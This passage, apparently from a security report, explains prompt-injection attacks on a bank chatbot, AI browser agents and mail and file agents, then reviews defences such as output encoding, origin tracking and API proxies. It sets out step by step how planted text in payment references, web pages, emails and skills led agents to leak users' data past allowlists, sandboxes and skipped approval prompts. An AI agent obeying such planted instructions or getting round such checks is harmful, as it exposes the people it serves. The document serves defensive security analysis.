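2. The customer logs in and asks the chatbot to list this month's transactions.
3. The chatbot retrieves both references, and the model turns them into working web code in its reply.
4. The bank's page inserts the reply as live HTML, and the customer's browser runs the code.
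5. The code loads a longer program from the attacker's server.
6. The program requests the customer's details from the bank. The request belongs to her authenticated session, so the bank answers it.
7. The program sends the details to an outside server.

As with the spreadsheet formulas, the chatbot only wrote text, and other software on the user's computer acted on it. The chatbot itself never had to contact an outside server.

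### How much the researchers proved

The program in the demonstration fetched only an email address. According to Positive Security, only the bank's multi-factor checks, which require further proof of identity such as a code from the customer's phone, restricted what else it could have done in the session. An attacker would still have had to pass those checks to move the customer's money, but probably not to see her balances and transactions, since customers can usually view these without another code once they have logged in. The researchers did not try to fetch that information.

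The evidence for the payment route is also weaker than the evidence for the PDF, where an ordinary request to add the payee was enough to trigger the attack. In the video of the bank transfer, the user's own prompt repeats some of the attacker's instructions, which a real victim would have no reason to type. Positive Security says it was testing on a live banking system with its company's real account, and did not want to send too many one-cent payments containing code or trigger too many refusals. The demonstration shows that payment references can carry pieces of code and that the bank's page would run the assembled code, but not how often the references alone would have led the model to assemble it.

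Like the researchers, criminals would have reason to be cautious, because a payment comes from an account whose holder a bank has identified, and a long series of failed attempts could attract attention. Someone who plants text on a web page runs less risk of being noticed. But fraudsters already use accounts opened in other people's names, and they could practise on their own accounts before paying a victim.

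Positive Security did not test two other possibilities. The bank advertised AI agents that continuously analyse transactions, and these might have flagged the strange payments or been open to manipulation themselves. The chatbot also forwarded one test conversation to a human support agent. If the support software displayed replies in the same unsafe way, the attacker's code could have run with the employee's access, which might extend to many customers.

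Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and asked for a short acknowledgement. It followed up at 13:57 on 15 July, and the bank replied nine minutes later. At 16:34 the bank wrote that the issue should be fixed, and by 17:15 the researchers had retested the chatbot, which now seemed to encode every reply. The bank had at first classed the finding as something users could do only to their own accounts. That would have been correct if customers had to type the code themselves, but the code could also arrive in a stranger's invoice or payment. Further explanation from the researchers resolved the disagreement.

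### Which protections would have broken each chain

The attack on bunq's assistant required only misleading the model, while the attack on the business bank also used a web flaw, which engineers can reliably fix. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) finds this combination across several kinds of attack on web applications. The weakness usually lies in a badly protected component, and the model converts an attacker's ordinary language into something that component will execute. The paper describes an earlier case at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, in which the model decoded a disguised piece of code and the chat page ran it, with access to the token that kept the user logged in.

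The business bank's fix, HTML encoding, replaces the characters that form tags with codes that make the browser display those characters as text. If a payee's name is a piece of code, the customer sees the code but it doesn't run. The *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, recommends encoding as a basic protection and notes that modern web development tools often do it automatically. Language models have no equivalent of encoding or of the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection.

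The encoding has to happen when the page displays the reply. If the bank had checked the payment references for HTML when they arrived, it would have found none, because the tags appeared only after the model rewrote the text. Microsoft's *Fixing the script* (2026) explains that cleaning text on arrival is fragile even without a language model, since an application may later use the same text in a place where different characters are dangerous. OWASP is similarly sceptical of firewalls that search for known attack strings. The bank's safeguard seems to have had this weakness, as it blocked a familiar piece of test code but let an unfamiliar one through. A filter that looks for planted instructions has much the same problem when it checks a payment reference before the model has processed it.

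Encoding is slightly awkward for chatbots because their replies often contain lists, tables and bold text, which a page that encodes everything will display as raw tags. OWASP instead recommends HTML sanitisation, in which a well-tested library removes the dangerous parts and keeps the harmless ones. The researcher at Positive Security had expected to encounter such a library, but the test code showed that nothing was sanitising the replies effectively. Chrome and related browsers also offer a setting called Trusted Types, which stops the riskiest functions for changing a page from accepting plain text until approved code has processed it. This protects the page if a developer forgets to sanitise a reply.

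The bank also lacked a content security policy, which could have stopped the browser from loading the longer program from the attacker's server and from sending the result out. OWASP and Microsoft both treat such a policy as an extra layer of defense alongside encoding, because developers easily make mistakes when writing one.

This advice was already familiar to people who build products on language models. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* tells developers to treat the model like any other user and to encode its output before displaying it. A bank's developers would presumably hesitate to put a stranger's text straight into a web page. They may have trusted the chatbot's reply because it came from the bank's own system, even though a stranger could influence it.

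Encoding would not have protected bunq's customers, because a phishing message in plain words contains no code and would still appear as the attacker intended. Encoding also leaves the business bank's chatbot open to the same kind of deception. Withholding payment references from the model would have stopped both attacks that arrived by bank transfer, but not the one in the PDF, because the customer had asked the chatbot to read that file.

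## Browser agents that can read a bank page and an attacker's page

In the attacks on bunq and the business bank, the attacker's text reached the customer through her own account or an invoice she uploaded. An agent in a browser can also pick up instructions from an unrelated website and follow them in a bank session that is already open. Since the 1990s, browsers have kept websites out of each other's data by restricting the programs that web pages contain, but those restrictions don't cover an agent that reads and types as the user does.

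### The rule between two tabs

Suppose Nadia, the bank customer in the earlier example, has her bank open in one tab and an attacker's recipe site in another. Like most web pages, the recipe page contains scripts, small programs that run in her browser. A script can make the browser request a page from the bank. If the script could also read the bank's reply, the attacker might get her balance.

The same-origin policy prevents this by letting a script read data only from pages that share its own page's origin, unless other sites allow it to read theirs. A page's origin consists of its protocol (such as https), its host name and its port number, which identifies a particular service on a server. Even the http and https versions of the same address have different origins, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. The University of Washington dates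 the policy to 1995. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist there, remembers having to be very careful about which websites she visited in those years.

A web page can display a page from another site in a frame, which is a window within the page. Adverts, videos and payment forms often appear this way. Both pages are visible on the screen, but the browser stops the code in each from reading the other's content.

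A browser lets people move data between sites themselves, because they presumably mean to do it. Nadia, for example, can copy her balance and paste it into a comment on the recipe site.

### How an agent carries data across

An agent's software gives the model the text of a page or a picture of it, then clicks and types what the model chooses. If the model has received both the bank page and the recipe page, the agent can type Nadia's balance into a form on the recipe page without any script reading data from another origin. The browser handles this typing much as it would Nadia's own, so the same-origin policy doesn't block it.

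An attacker's text can achieve things that the attacker's script can't. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that browsers decide what a piece of content can do from its type and source. Text can't send a request, whatever its wording, but an agent that reads it may send one.

An agent can have both the bank's data and the attacker's text in its context if one page contains the other in a frame or if the agent reads two tabs at once. This can also happen when it visits the pages one after the other, because it keeps a history of what it has seen during a task.

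### What the Washington researchers tested

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined how seven products handle these situations. They tested the then-current versions in late January and early February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Atlas twice, with and without Agent Mode, which let it act on web pages.

The researchers built test pages about a person called Alice. The main page said that she liked cats, and a frame from a different site said that she liked horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked, according to the website. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. They also opened a page about koalas in another tab to test whether the agent read other tabs.

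Other tests covered hidden text, text further down the page, and words the user had typed into a form. The researchers also asked each agent to fill in two text fields. Then they showed it a page and told it to follow whatever instructions the page contained. This was a crude stand-in for an injection, since a real victim would not give the agent such broad permission.

| Product | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed text at the user's request | Typed text at the page's request |
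|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
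| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" means the agent did it at least once. After a failure, the researchers tried at least three more times in new chats, but a "no" still doesn't prove that the agent couldn't do it.

Four products gave the agent the contents of the frame, and all four could also type into web pages. An attacker who got an instruction past the model would therefore have private data to take and a way to send it out. Copilot in Edge read tabs from other sites without asking, but said it could not control anything on a page. That rules out one way to send data out, but the study did not test the others.

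Firefox was the most restrictive browser and the least useful. When the user clicked its summary button, it sent the model only the text of the main page. The model had no information that a frame existed, so no wording on the page could have made it read one. The limit in Atlas without Agent Mode looked weaker. In early experiments, Atlas sometimes included a frame's text in its summaries, so the researchers suspected that the model was receiving the text but declining to use it.

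All the products could read pages as the logged-in user sees them, although Atlas in Agent Mode could do so only if the user had turned on its logged-in setting. Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read what the user had typed into a password field, where the screen shows only dots. Claude could run its own scripts inside other sites' pages because it was a browser extension with permission to work on every site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider running scripts in this way the most dangerous capability an agent can have.

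Microsoft helped fund the research with gifts. The results don't seem to favour the company, since its Edge browser was the only product whose agent freely read tabs from other sites.

### The attack on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner then carried out a theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, using their own test pages:

1. The user opens the attacker's page, which contains planted text and a form.
2. The page displays a page from another site in a frame. The same-origin policy keeps the attacker's scripts from reading it.
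3. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
4. The agent reads both the attacker's page and the frame, and follows the planted text.
5. It types a summary, including the frame's contents, into the attacker's form.
6. The form submits itself, and the attacker's server receives the summary.

The agent did not need to type anything into the page, because the user wanted the summary in the chat. A browser that let the agent only read while summarizing would have stopped the theft at step 5.

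The attack also worked in the opposite direction, with a hostile frame taking text from the page around it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found only the preconditions for a theft in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. The agents could read the frame and type into a page, but they refused a simple injection, and the researchers did not try a more sophisticated one. They showed that the browsers' design would not prevent a theft if an injection succeeded, but they did not show that an injection would succeed against these three products.

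The evidence on Atlas is also limited. The paper calls the planted text "simplified" and gives no success rate, and the stolen text was harmless.

The researchers also described a way to mislead users without injection. Some agents remember what they have read and use it in later conversations. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, gathered from various pages and chats. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a fake bank site could get a false phone number into an agent's memory in the same way. If a customer later asked for her bank's number, the agent might give her the fraudster's. They did not test this with a bank, but they saw Atlas confuse which information had come from which page.

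### Pages that refuse a frame, and adverts that don't need one

The paper illustrates the attack with a bank's page embedded in the attacker's page. This would probably fail with most real banks. Websites can block browsers from displaying their pages in other sites' frames, and banks have long had reason to do so, because an attacker could otherwise trick customers into clicking on a hidden bank page. Browsers may also withhold the bank's cookies when its page appears inside another site, in which case the frame would show a login form instead of an account. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge both obstacles and say that frames from other sites generally don't contain secrets.

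They are more worried about a hostile advert in a frame on a page that the user opened herself and is already logged in to. Blocking other sites from showing that page in a frame doesn't help, because it is the outer page. If she asks the agent to summarise the page, the agent reads the advert along with her private data.

Banks probably show few outside adverts next to account details, but webmail and personal finance sites often show them, and an inbox may contain statements. Iqbal cites measurements that found outside content on 92% of web pages, with a median of 66 outside parties per site among the thousand most popular sites.

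Hiding frames from the agent would block some of these attacks. But a company that supplies adverts or other services often has a script in the main page that can write text straight into it. The browser treats that text as the site's own, and an agent that trusted everything outside a frame would trust it too. Iqbal examined 1,270 real web pages and found that the browser's usual method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

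### Opening the private page directly: the Comet cases

An attacker doesn't need a frame if the agent will open the private page itself. Researchers had shown this on Comet well before the Washington study.

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes several exploits from the April 2025 audit. In each one, a user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and her Gmail messages ended up on the attacker's server.

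In most of these attacks, the attacker's page gave the agent a false reason to visit other addresses, such as that the page came in several parts or that the agent had to pass a security check. One of the addresses redirected to Gmail, where the user was logged in. The agent read her mail as the missing part of the page and submitted it to the attacker. Gmail opened as an ordinary page with the user's cookies, so restrictions on frames did not apply. A safeguard that checked only the address the agent requested would have missed the redirect.

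Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said that the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But on 25 July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported another attack on Comet with a similar result. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, set out the steps:

1. The attacker puts hidden instructions in a comment on Reddit.
2. A user opens the discussion and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page.
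3. The agent follows the instructions, opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads her email address.
4. It starts a login with that address, and Perplexity emails her a one-time code.
5. The agent opens Gmail, where she is logged in, and reads the code.
6. It posts the address and the code in a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker could use the two to take over her Perplexity account. One-time codes are meant to stop someone who knows only a person's email address or password, but they don't help if an agent can read the inbox and pass on the code. A financial service that sends login codes by email would have the same weakness.

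Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had solved the problem. Brave published its findings a week later, then found in further tests that Comet was still not fully protected.

Chaikin and Sahib wrote that attacks like this make protections such as the same-origin policy "effectively useless". That is true of the agent's own actions, but the policy still stops ordinary scripts on the hostile page from reading the bank page, whether or not the visitor uses an agent.

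### Four zones and the routes between them

Trail of Bits later tested several browsers, which it did not name because their makers declined coordinated disclosure. From this work it drew up a model with four trust zones, areas whose data should not mix without some control:

- the chat, which includes the conversation and the agent's working memory on the user's computer
- outside companies' servers, mainly those that run the model
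- the websites where the user has data, each a separate zone in its own right
- the wider internet, including sites and files controlled by attackers

The same-origin policy separates websites, but an agent's tools create new routes between them. In the Comet attacks, private data passed from Gmail through the chat to the internet.

Data can also move from the chat into the user's browsing. Trail of Bits made a page that led an agent to log the user in to the attacker's account without her noticing. She might then enter private information there, thinking the account was hers, such as by uploading a month of invoices to an accounting site. The agent wouldn't have to read or send any of them.

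### The case for assuming an injection

OpenAI declined the Washington report because the researchers didn't have an end-to-end prompt injection. A company that receives many security reports can reasonably ask for a working attack, since many theoretical flaws are harmless in practice.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied what protects the user after an injection has succeeded. They assumed a successful injection because researchers keep finding new ones, and because better training still can't guarantee that a model will refuse injected instructions. OpenAI had acknowledged that injections would remain a problem. If the browser depends on the model to refuse, the same-origin policy is only as strong as that refusal. In an ordinary browser, the wording of a hostile page doesn't affect whether it can read a bank's page.

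Later events suggest the assumption was reasonable. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that the security firm LayerX got sensitive data out of all six AI browser tools it tested, and that most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem. Constantin (July 2026), in *AI agent security*, counted Claude for Chrome among the agents that four research teams had broken in ten days.

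Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They created imitation websites, including a bank with balances and transactions, and had the agent do an ordinary task there that involved private data. The user then moved to a page resembling a social network, a discussion site or an online form, and gave the agent another harmless task. This second page contained a planted request for the data from the first. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data the attacker wanted into the second page.

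Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, leaked the banking data in 9 of 15 runs. Comet leaked it in 10 of 15 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 9 of 15 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Online forms were the most dangerous destination overall, perhaps because filling in a form already involves entering the user's details.

The tests included only three runs for each type of destination. The agent had also just handled the private data at the user's request, so the attacker didn't have to make it open the bank's page. The results for Comet with a Claude model are weak evidence about Anthropic's own extension, which has different safeguards and now runs newer models. Even so, the tests produced complete thefts across sites on two of the four products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner had singled out, and none required the bank to allow frames.

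Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, without an attacker. They put a page with private data in a frame on another site and asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box. It copied private data into the outer site in every run. The researchers saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites separately and neither contained planted text. Frames can therefore cause leaks even with a model that resists every injection, if the user asks it to write a summary on the outer site.

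### What the companies have changed

Atlas, the only product on which the Washington attack fully worked, no longer exists; OpenAI scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company moved the agent's browsing to the ChatGPT desktop app, which supports multiple tabs and account logins. It also offers a Chrome extension. The Atlas results don't necessarily hold for these products, but support for more tabs and logins gives an agent more private data to read, so the researchers' questions still apply.

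Before the Washington tests, Google had described a design that hides frames unrelated to the user's task. But Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the first version was simpler, which may explain why Gemini still read the test frame. Anthropic blocks Claude from opening some sensitive sites, including banks, but this doesn't protect a bank statement in an inbox.

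*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented containment for Comet beyond measures against prompt injection. Wang and colleagues tested BrowseSafe, a detector of planted text in web pages that came from research Polley co-wrote. Depending on the type of site, it missed 41% to 64% of the pages with planted text and wrongly flagged 7% to 39% of the clean ones. Comet may combine such a detector with other defences, but these error rates are too high for the detector to protect a bank session on its own.

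The University of Washington says that Perplexity also declined the researchers' report, that Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, and that Google, Microsoft and Brave had useful discussions with the team. Some entries in the table are probably out of date, since Chrome gained the ability to type into pages during the tests. An agent that can read one site and write to another can still carry data between them.

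In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid these browsers for now. In their later, milder advice for the public, they urge caution and warn particularly about Claude for Chrome because it can run scripts. Someone who wants to use an agent anyway can run it in a separate browser that isn't logged in to her bank or email. Trail of Bits recommends that browser makers build in this kind of separation, although it removes much of the convenience.

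### Extending the same-origin policy to agents

Trail of Bits also proposes a version of the same-origin policy for agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat, and the list would determine which requests the agent can make:

- If the list is empty, the agent can contact any site.
- If it contains one origin, the agent can contact only that origin.
- If it contains several, the agent can't make any requests, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model.

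In Nadia's case, opening the bank page would put the bank on the list, and the browser would then block the request that carried her balance to an outside server. The Comet attacks would fail earlier, because the attacker's page would be on the list from the start and the agent could not open Gmail.

The browser can enforce this rule without judging whether any text is malicious. But the rule would also prevent the agent from copying transactions from a bank to an accounting site, which is the sort of job people want to hand over. It also doesn't restrict what the agent does within the bank's own site, so text planted in a payment reference could still make the agent send a message or a payment to the attacker through the bank.

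SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, is more flexible. It labels each piece of data with the origin it came from, and anything the agent summarises or calculates from the data keeps those labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin and prompts the user for permission if they differ. Nadia could therefore let the agent send her transactions to an accounting site but not to a recipe site.

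With SOPGuard switched on, no data crossed between sites without permission in the main tests. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer. The weak point is that the model has to identify which earlier data a new sentence is based on. Attackers can plant text to mislead it into naming the wrong source. Attacks designed to do this succeeded slightly more often than the original ones, although they took many more attempts to develop. The researchers describe the check only for tools that type text into pages. The agent in Nadia's case sent her balance by opening an address, so the browser would have to check addresses as well.

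Iqbal's system, INTACT, addresses hostile text in the main page. It records which party's script created or changed each element, and the model considers the elements one at a time. An advert's text isn't present when the model decides what to do with the site's own form, so it can't influence that decision. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent. The attacks that got past INTACT's planning stage could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The separation disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks. INTACT doesn't cover attacks that span several pages, like those on Comet.

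*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) applies similar ideas to a proposed web standard that would let pages offer tools directly to agents. It ties each tool to the party that registered it, so a script from one company can't pass off its tool as another's.

SOPGuard and INTACT both leave some decisions to the user. SOPGuard's warning names the site the data came from and the site it would go to, which is more than the first approval prompt in Claude for Excel showed. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that frequent prompts make people less careful. A user who moves figures between her bank and her accounting software every day would see the same warning each time, and might approve it just as quickly on the day it named a different site.

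## Mail and file agents that leak through trusted services

The defences proposed for browser agents compare the site that data came from with the site it would go to. They offer little protection if the attacker collects the data on a site the agent is already allowed to contact. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic each serve many customers from a few domain names, and an attacker can also open an account.

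In the first five months of 2026, PromptArmor, the firm behind the spreadsheet attacks, published demonstrations of attacks on three assistants that work with mail and files. Data from Superhuman AI and Claude Cowork went to domains that the products permitted. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork sent its own user a message that leaked the data when opened.

### Superhuman AI: a form on Google's domain

Superhuman's assistant searches and summarises the user's inbox, and the application's content security policy allowed images from the Google domain that hosts Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes the attack:

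1. The attacker creates a Google Form and sends the user an email containing planted instructions. She doesn't have to open it.
2. She asks the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail.
3. The assistant retrieves the attacker's email together with the others. The planted text falsely presents the form as a way for her to give feedback on the search results.
4. The model includes an image in its answer. The image's address is the address of the form, with the contents of her other emails filled in as a response.
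5. Her browser tries to load the image. Google records the request as a completed form, and the attacker reads it.

The attacker received the data as soon as the answer appeared. The attack used the assistant's access to the inbox and the browser's permission to load images from Google, and neither involved an approval prompt. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, through one answer and parts of more than 40 emails through another.

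PromptArmor reported the flaw on the night of Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman acknowledged the report the same day. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first patch on Tuesday. Further patches followed until 11 January, the day before publication.

Taking the Google domain off the list would not have been enough, because Superhuman's assistant could also open any web address to answer questions, including one on an attacker's own server. A related product, Superhuman Go, reads web pages and connects to the user's other accounts. When a user asked it for help with bad reviews, planted text on the review site made it leak quarterly financial figures from her Gmail through an image on the attacker's domain.

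### Claude Cowork: Anthropic's service, the attacker's account

Claude Cowork is a desktop agent that works on files in a folder the user selects. Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026, and PromptArmor published an attack on it two days later. Cowork runs the code it writes inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code away from the rest of the user's system. The virtual machine could contact only a short list of domains. One was the domain of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. The API also lets customers store files.

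According to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the attack went as follows:

1. The user connects a folder of confidential property documents.
2. She uploads a "skill" she found online. A skill is a file of instructions that teaches the agent how to do a particular job. This one contains hidden text and the attacker's API key, a secret code that identifies the attacker's Anthropic account.
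3. She asks Cowork to analyse her documents using the skill.
4. The agent follows the hidden text and uploads the largest file it can find to Anthropic, using the attacker's key.
5. The network check allows the request because it is going to Anthropic. Anthropic's server stores the file in the attacker's account.
6. The attacker logs in and can ask Claude questions about the file.

The stolen file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. The agent uploaded it while still working, without asking for approval. There was no obvious reason for Anthropic's server to reject the upload, since the key was valid and customers routinely upload files.

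PromptArmor ran this version on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records by the same route after reading a malicious guide for software developers.

Anthropic had known about the route before it launched Cowork. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger used it in October 2025 to steal a conversation from Claude's ordinary chat product. Anthropic's bug-reporting programme closed his report within an hour as a model safety issue, which was out of scope. Five days later Anthropic told him this had been a mistake. Rehberger's attack worked on the first try, but Claude then kept refusing because it found the key in the planted text suspicious, and he had to revise the text. A check that looked only at the domain could not have detected any of these attempts.

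Cowork's early users had to rely largely on their own vigilance. Anthropic advised them to keep sensitive files away from the agent and to watch for suspicious actions. Willison thought it was unfair to ask this of people who aren't programmers. Even a programmer could have missed this theft, because the upload appeared inside a collapsed block of commands and went to Anthropic itself.

Anthropic later changed the design to include a proxy, which *How we contain Claude across products* describes as a program inside the virtual machine that intercepts all traffic to the company's API. The proxy allows only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make a server fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy on the user's computer because its servers can't tell whether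 a request came from Cowork or another program.

### Copilot Cowork: a message to oneself

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork also uses Claude models, but it runs in Microsoft's cloud and works with the user's mail, files and Teams messages. It can read nearly everything the user can. Microsoft's *Application card* for the product calls action approval its "primary safety mechanism". The agent is supposed to show the user a preview and wait for approval before it sends an email or posts a message.

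PromptArmor found that Cowork skipped this step when the user was the recipient, and that she had no setting to change this. The exception probably seemed harmless, since nobody else receives the message and people want their daily briefings to arrive without a prompt. But a message can contain images from outside servers. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, the theft takes place in two stages:

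1. The user uploads a skill from the internet. Five of its 81 lines are planted instructions.
2. She asks Cowork to review what she worked on that week, and the agent loads the skill.
3. The planted lines falsely describe a service that makes previews of documents. The agent obtains a download link for each of her files. Anyone who has such a link can download the file without logging in.
4. The agent sends her a Teams message containing images. Their addresses lead to the attacker's server and include the download links.
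5. Later she opens the message. Teams requests the images, which sends the links to the attacker.
6. The attacker uses the links to download the files from Microsoft.

The attacker's server only had to collect the links, because the files came straight from Microsoft's storage. The links left after the agent had finished its task, so stopping it then would have achieved nothing. Its activity log showed that it had posted a message but not what the message contained. The request to the attacker's server came from Teams, so anyone monitoring the network would have had to connect it to something the agent did earlier. Some messaging apps don't have this delay. PromptArmor has shown that apps that generate link previews can send out the data as soon as the agent replies.

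The attack worked in all five trials. The same planted text led to the theft of more documents with Claude Opus 4.7 selected than with the automatic setting, which switched between Opus and a smaller model. This was because Opus searched more thoroughly for the user's recent work.

Anthropic reports a far lower attack success rate for Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark, at about 0.1% for single attempts and 5% to 6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. PromptArmor's result measures something different, because PromptArmor was repeating an attack that already worked and had put the planted text in a skill, which an agent is meant to obey. Anthropic found a similar weakness in February 2026, when one of its researchers tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that included an instruction to send out login credentials. The instruction appeared to come from the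 user, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 runs.

Users can also schedule Copilot Cowork to do a job regularly, such as a weekly review. A poisoned skill could then steal new files every week.

PromptArmor published the attack to warn users of a risk in the product's design, and reports no fix from Microsoft. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) listed "actions involving other people" among those that need approval. That wording still leaves out messages to oneself. The same page states that users are responsible for whatever Copilot does on their behalf.

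PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw that let a malicious program in a skill get out of the agent's restricted environment, or sandbox. The sandbox blocked direct internet access, but a Microsoft service outside it would fetch files from any address the program supplied. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it. This mitigation doesn't by itself prevent Teams from loading an image.

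Administrators can stop the agent from obtaining download links by blocking downloads from a particular SharePoint site (SharePoint is Microsoft's file-sharing service for companies). This protects the files, but employees can then view them only in a browser and can't print them or open them in desktop Excel. Few finance departments would accept that. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) also recommends that administrators review skills before anyone uses them and forbid employees from choosing "Don't ask again" on approval prompts. A reviewer might catch the five planted lines, but the rule about prompts would not have helped here because no prompt appeared.

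Microsoft could solve the problem more easily by removing outside images from messages that the agent writes, since a summary of someone's week rarely needs a picture from an unknown server. Asking users to approve every message the agent sends them would be less effective, because users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted about 93% of its permission requests.

### Which service, and whose account

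Superhuman's policy and Claude Cowork's network check both worked as designed. A domain allowlist restricts which services an agent can contact, and Google and Anthropic were acceptable services. The designers should also have considered whose account would receive the data. Anthropic now calls an entry on such a list a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available at that domain. An attacker who misleads the agent can use all of those functions.

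Website owners faced this problem before AI agents existed. In 2020, researchers at the security firm PerimeterX pointed out that malicious code on a shop's website could send customers' data to the thief's Google Analytics account. Many shops used Google Analytics to count visitors, so their content security policies allowed it. Security Boulevard's *When is a “CSP bypass” not a CSP bypass?* (2020) objected that nobody had bypassed the policy and that the loophole was in Google's service. This distinction affects who should fix the loophole, but in either case the shop's policy did not protect its customers. PerimeterX proposed, in work now on HUMAN Security's site, that services put the account's identifier in the web address, where a policy could check it.

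ChatGPT had a similar weakness in 2025. It checked each image's address before displaying it and blocked an image from an unfamiliar server that Zenity Labs tried. But it accepted images from Microsoft's cloud storage, where anyone can rent space and log requests.

Some lists of allowed sites are careless. According to Willison, the default list in Google's programming tool Antigravity included a site built to record incoming requests. Google could delete that entry without much loss, but a company whose staff use Google Docs or Microsoft storage every day can't easily block those services.

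### Tying requests to the right account

In October 2025, Rehberger proposed that Claude's sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's Anthropic account. Anthropic's proxy now does roughly this for Cowork. Anthropic can enforce the rule because it runs both the agent and the service, so it knows which token a genuine request will carry. It doesn't know this for other companies' services. The list of domains Rehberger examined also included GitHub, where anyone can open an account, and he thought it quite possible that other domains on the list allowed similar thefts. Each of these domains would need its own rule.

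The proxy also adds a point of failure. Anthropic says that the standard isolation software in its products has held up well, but that the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed in Cowork.

Companies can impose a similar rule on their own networks. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a system in which a customer's proxy attaches a list of approved organisations to every request sent to Claude. Anthropic then refuses requests from any other organisation's account. The system is mainly meant to keep employees from using personal accounts at work, but it also covers API keys, so it would probably have blocked the upload in PromptArmor's attack.

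To attach the list, the company has to decrypt its employees' traffic, which makes the proxy an attractive target. Anthropic offers the feature only to enterprise customers and organisations that use its developer console. For the equivalent control in ChatGPT, OpenAI requires companies to install their own certificates on employees' devices to keep its desktop and mobile apps working. The protection also applies only to traffic that goes through the company's network. In the version for US government agencies, Anthropic applies no restriction if a request arrives without the list, as it would from a laptop that doesn't use the proxy. The service receiving the request also has to support the restriction. *Configure Custom Headers*, a page of Microsoft's documentation, gives separate settings for ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub, and the September 2026 version covers only services with this support.

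Checking the sender's account would probably not have protected Superhuman's users. A Google Form can accept responses from people who aren't logged in, and if the user was logged in to Google, the request may well have come from her own account. The attacker's account owned the form, so a rule for this case has to be based on who can read the data, which is harder to determine from outside Google. Superhuman could have allowed only particular forms or documents by their full addresses, but someone would have had to keep that list up to date.

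OpenAI has tried to avoid the question of accounts. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, January 2026) rejects lists of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site may redirect the agent to another site. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler would not have found a link with someone's emails written into it, even on Google's domain, so the agent would have to look for another source or show the user a warning. Many harmless pages are also missing from the crawler's index, so the agent will sometimes skip a page or show a warning unnecessarily.

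An attacker can still leak a little data by making the agent choose among addresses that already exist, since the choice conveys information. Claude's tool for fetching web pages had a similar rule against addresses the model had composed itself. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around it and extracted a user's name, city and employer by getting Claude to follow a series of links on a site he had prepared. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. The method is too slow to leak a financial model, but it could leak an account balance, which is only a few digits long.

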